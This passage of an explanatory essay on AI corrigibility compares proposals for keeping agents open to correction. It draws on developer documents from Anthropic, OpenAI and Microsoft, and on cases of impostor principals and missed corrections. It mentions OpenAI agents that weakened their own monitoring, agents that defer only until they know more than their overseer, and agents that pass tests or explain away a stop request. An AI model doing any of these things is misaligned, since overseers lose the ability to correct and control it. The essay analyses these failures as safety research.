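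Gillen expects the same with AI. Developers can test a system before it has done years of research and redesigned parts of itself, but the faults that matter may appear only afterwards. For example, an agent might defer to its overseer only when it thinks she knows more than it does. This would look like reliable deference until the agent knew more than she did. An agent that wanted to help couldn't easily report such a fault, since it would also be guessing about conditions it hadn't met. Training it on each failure might just teach it to pass the tests.

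In the comments, a reader asks why an agent couldn't notice such a fault as it appeared and warn people before acting on it. Gillen agrees that this is possible but thinks most such changes happen too quickly. The reader replies that people can take years to break a habit they no longer endorse, and often lose their religion in stages. Gillen accepts that the comparison with religion is decent, but expects an AI that can redesign itself to change faster than a person.

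The disagreement is hard to settle because both sides are extrapolating from people and ships. Christiano's picture seems reasonable for the manager's report, because each new quarter produces tables that she can check. Gillen's criticism applies mainly to systems that will face conditions their developers can't reproduce in advance. It has persuaded Harms, whose proposal relied on the basin, to take the difficulty more seriously.

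### What developers ask of their models

AI companies now include some of these ideas in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude says that imperfect training could have left the model with mistaken views or harmful values. It also says that Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight, even when confident in its own reasoning. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to avoid retraining or shutdown.

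The constitution also says that this priority shouldn't depend on Claude being uncertain of its own judgement. A model that followed this would avoid fully updated deference. The constitution gives Claude many other values too, and Potham and Harms would worry that those could compete with accepting correction.

OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec bases its guidance on faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value, within OpenAI's limits and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for judgement, and a model that has misread someone could use that judgement badly.

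Microsoft published a draft AI code of conduct in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

A model has to interpret these documents using the same understanding that may be mistaken. The OpenAI agents that took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring may not have recognised that they were undermining oversight.

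### The wrong person, or a missed correction

An agent that accepts every correction can still go wrong if it mistakes someone else for its principal. For example, a colleague might email the agent under the manager's name and tell it to send last year's figures to a new address. The agent may also fail to recognise a correction from its principal. If the manager writes, "Are you sure about July?", the agent might answer "Yes" and carry on.

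No experiment compares the four proposals on these cases, but their designs suggest how each would fare.

| Proposal | The agent mistakes an impostor for its principal | The agent doesn't recognise a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correction as the only goal | It helps the impostor control it, and has no other goal to hold it back | It carries on, although it would have changed course if it had understood |
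| Hudson's changed reward | It accepts changes from anyone who controls the approved channel | It still obeys a signal in that channel, but may ignore a remark made elsewhere |
| Correctable rules | The impostor can change its rules, including the one for identifying its principal | It can reinterpret the remark later, if another correction gets through |
| Self-repair | It gets better at serving the impostor | It can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed |

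Hudson's design depends least on the agent's judgement, because engineers decide in advance which channel counts for corrections. They can also protect that channel with passwords. But the manager has to know which channel to use. If she types her objection into the chat when only a settings page counts, the agent has no special reason to act on it.

Potham and Harms plan tests that include unclear authority and conflicts between several people. They also want to compare ways of storing what the model knows about its principal, such as in the conversation, a standing prompt or the model's weights. A record in the conversation would probably be easier to change than one in the weights, both for an impostor and for the real principal correcting a mistake.

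An agent can reduce the risk by accepting requests to stop more readily than requests to do more. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be more suspicious of messages that unlock new behaviour than of those that ask for more caution. The manager's agent could pause when anyone in the company objects to a table, but require her confirmation before it sends data to a new address. Pausing isn't always safe, as the example of the toddler in the self-driving car shows, but it does little harm in most office work.

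Arbital's hard problem also applies here. An agent might conclude that the manager probably pressed stop by accident, or that "Are you sure?" was only small talk. If it trusts that conclusion, it can ignore her while believing that it accepts correction. An agent that distrusted its own explanation of her corrections would stop and ask her.

### When the principal is harmful or mistaken

A corrigible agent may also accept changes that make it worse. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* replies to a critic who says AI safety researchers call an AI dangerous if it fights attempts to change its values, and say anyone can easily turn it evil if it doesn't. The post answers that researchers had argued for years that AIs shouldn't resist such changes, so they didn't invent their concern about resistance to fit a result.

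That shows the researchers were consistent, but the critic is right that both kinds of AI can be dangerous. The main argument for accepting correction is that an agent with bad values may be just as confident as one with good values. A rule that lets an agent resist when it is sure its principal is wrong would therefore let both resist.

Suppose an agent is sure that 100 of its principal's corrections are mistaken, and it is right about 90 of them. Accepting a mistaken correction wastes 2 hours, because the principal soon notices and reverses it, while resisting a valid one wastes 50 hours, because the agent's error keeps spreading.

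accepting all 100 costs 90 × 2 = 180 hours

resisting all 100 costs 10 × 50 = 500 hours

The agent should accept every correction, even though it is usually right. But if the principal couldn't undo a mistaken correction, and each one also wasted 50 hours, the mistaken corrections would waste 4,500 hours in total. The argument for accepting correction is therefore much stronger when people can notice and reverse their own mistakes. Accepting correction also sacrifices some performance, since Milli and colleagues showed that a robot with a correct model of a person's preferences does better by disobeying bad orders.

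This argument largely leaves out the case of a principal who means harm. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude can refuse to help with a harmful plan, and should withdraw its help if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or is training it without authorisation. Even then, it shouldn't deceive people or fight a shutdown. Under Harms's proposal, a model would obey its principal even when the order is harmful, after checking that she understands the consequences. Ordinary users wouldn't have that authority, and the model would help them only within limits its principal had set.

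Refusal gives limited protection, because whoever controls an agent's training can train it to stop refusing. Hudson acknowledges that people could use correction to make a broadly beneficial AI serve a few private interests, and calls for rules on who may change an AI and in what ways. Potham and Harms suggest certifying principals, auditing their instructions, holding them legally responsible, and building in technical limits that no principal can override.
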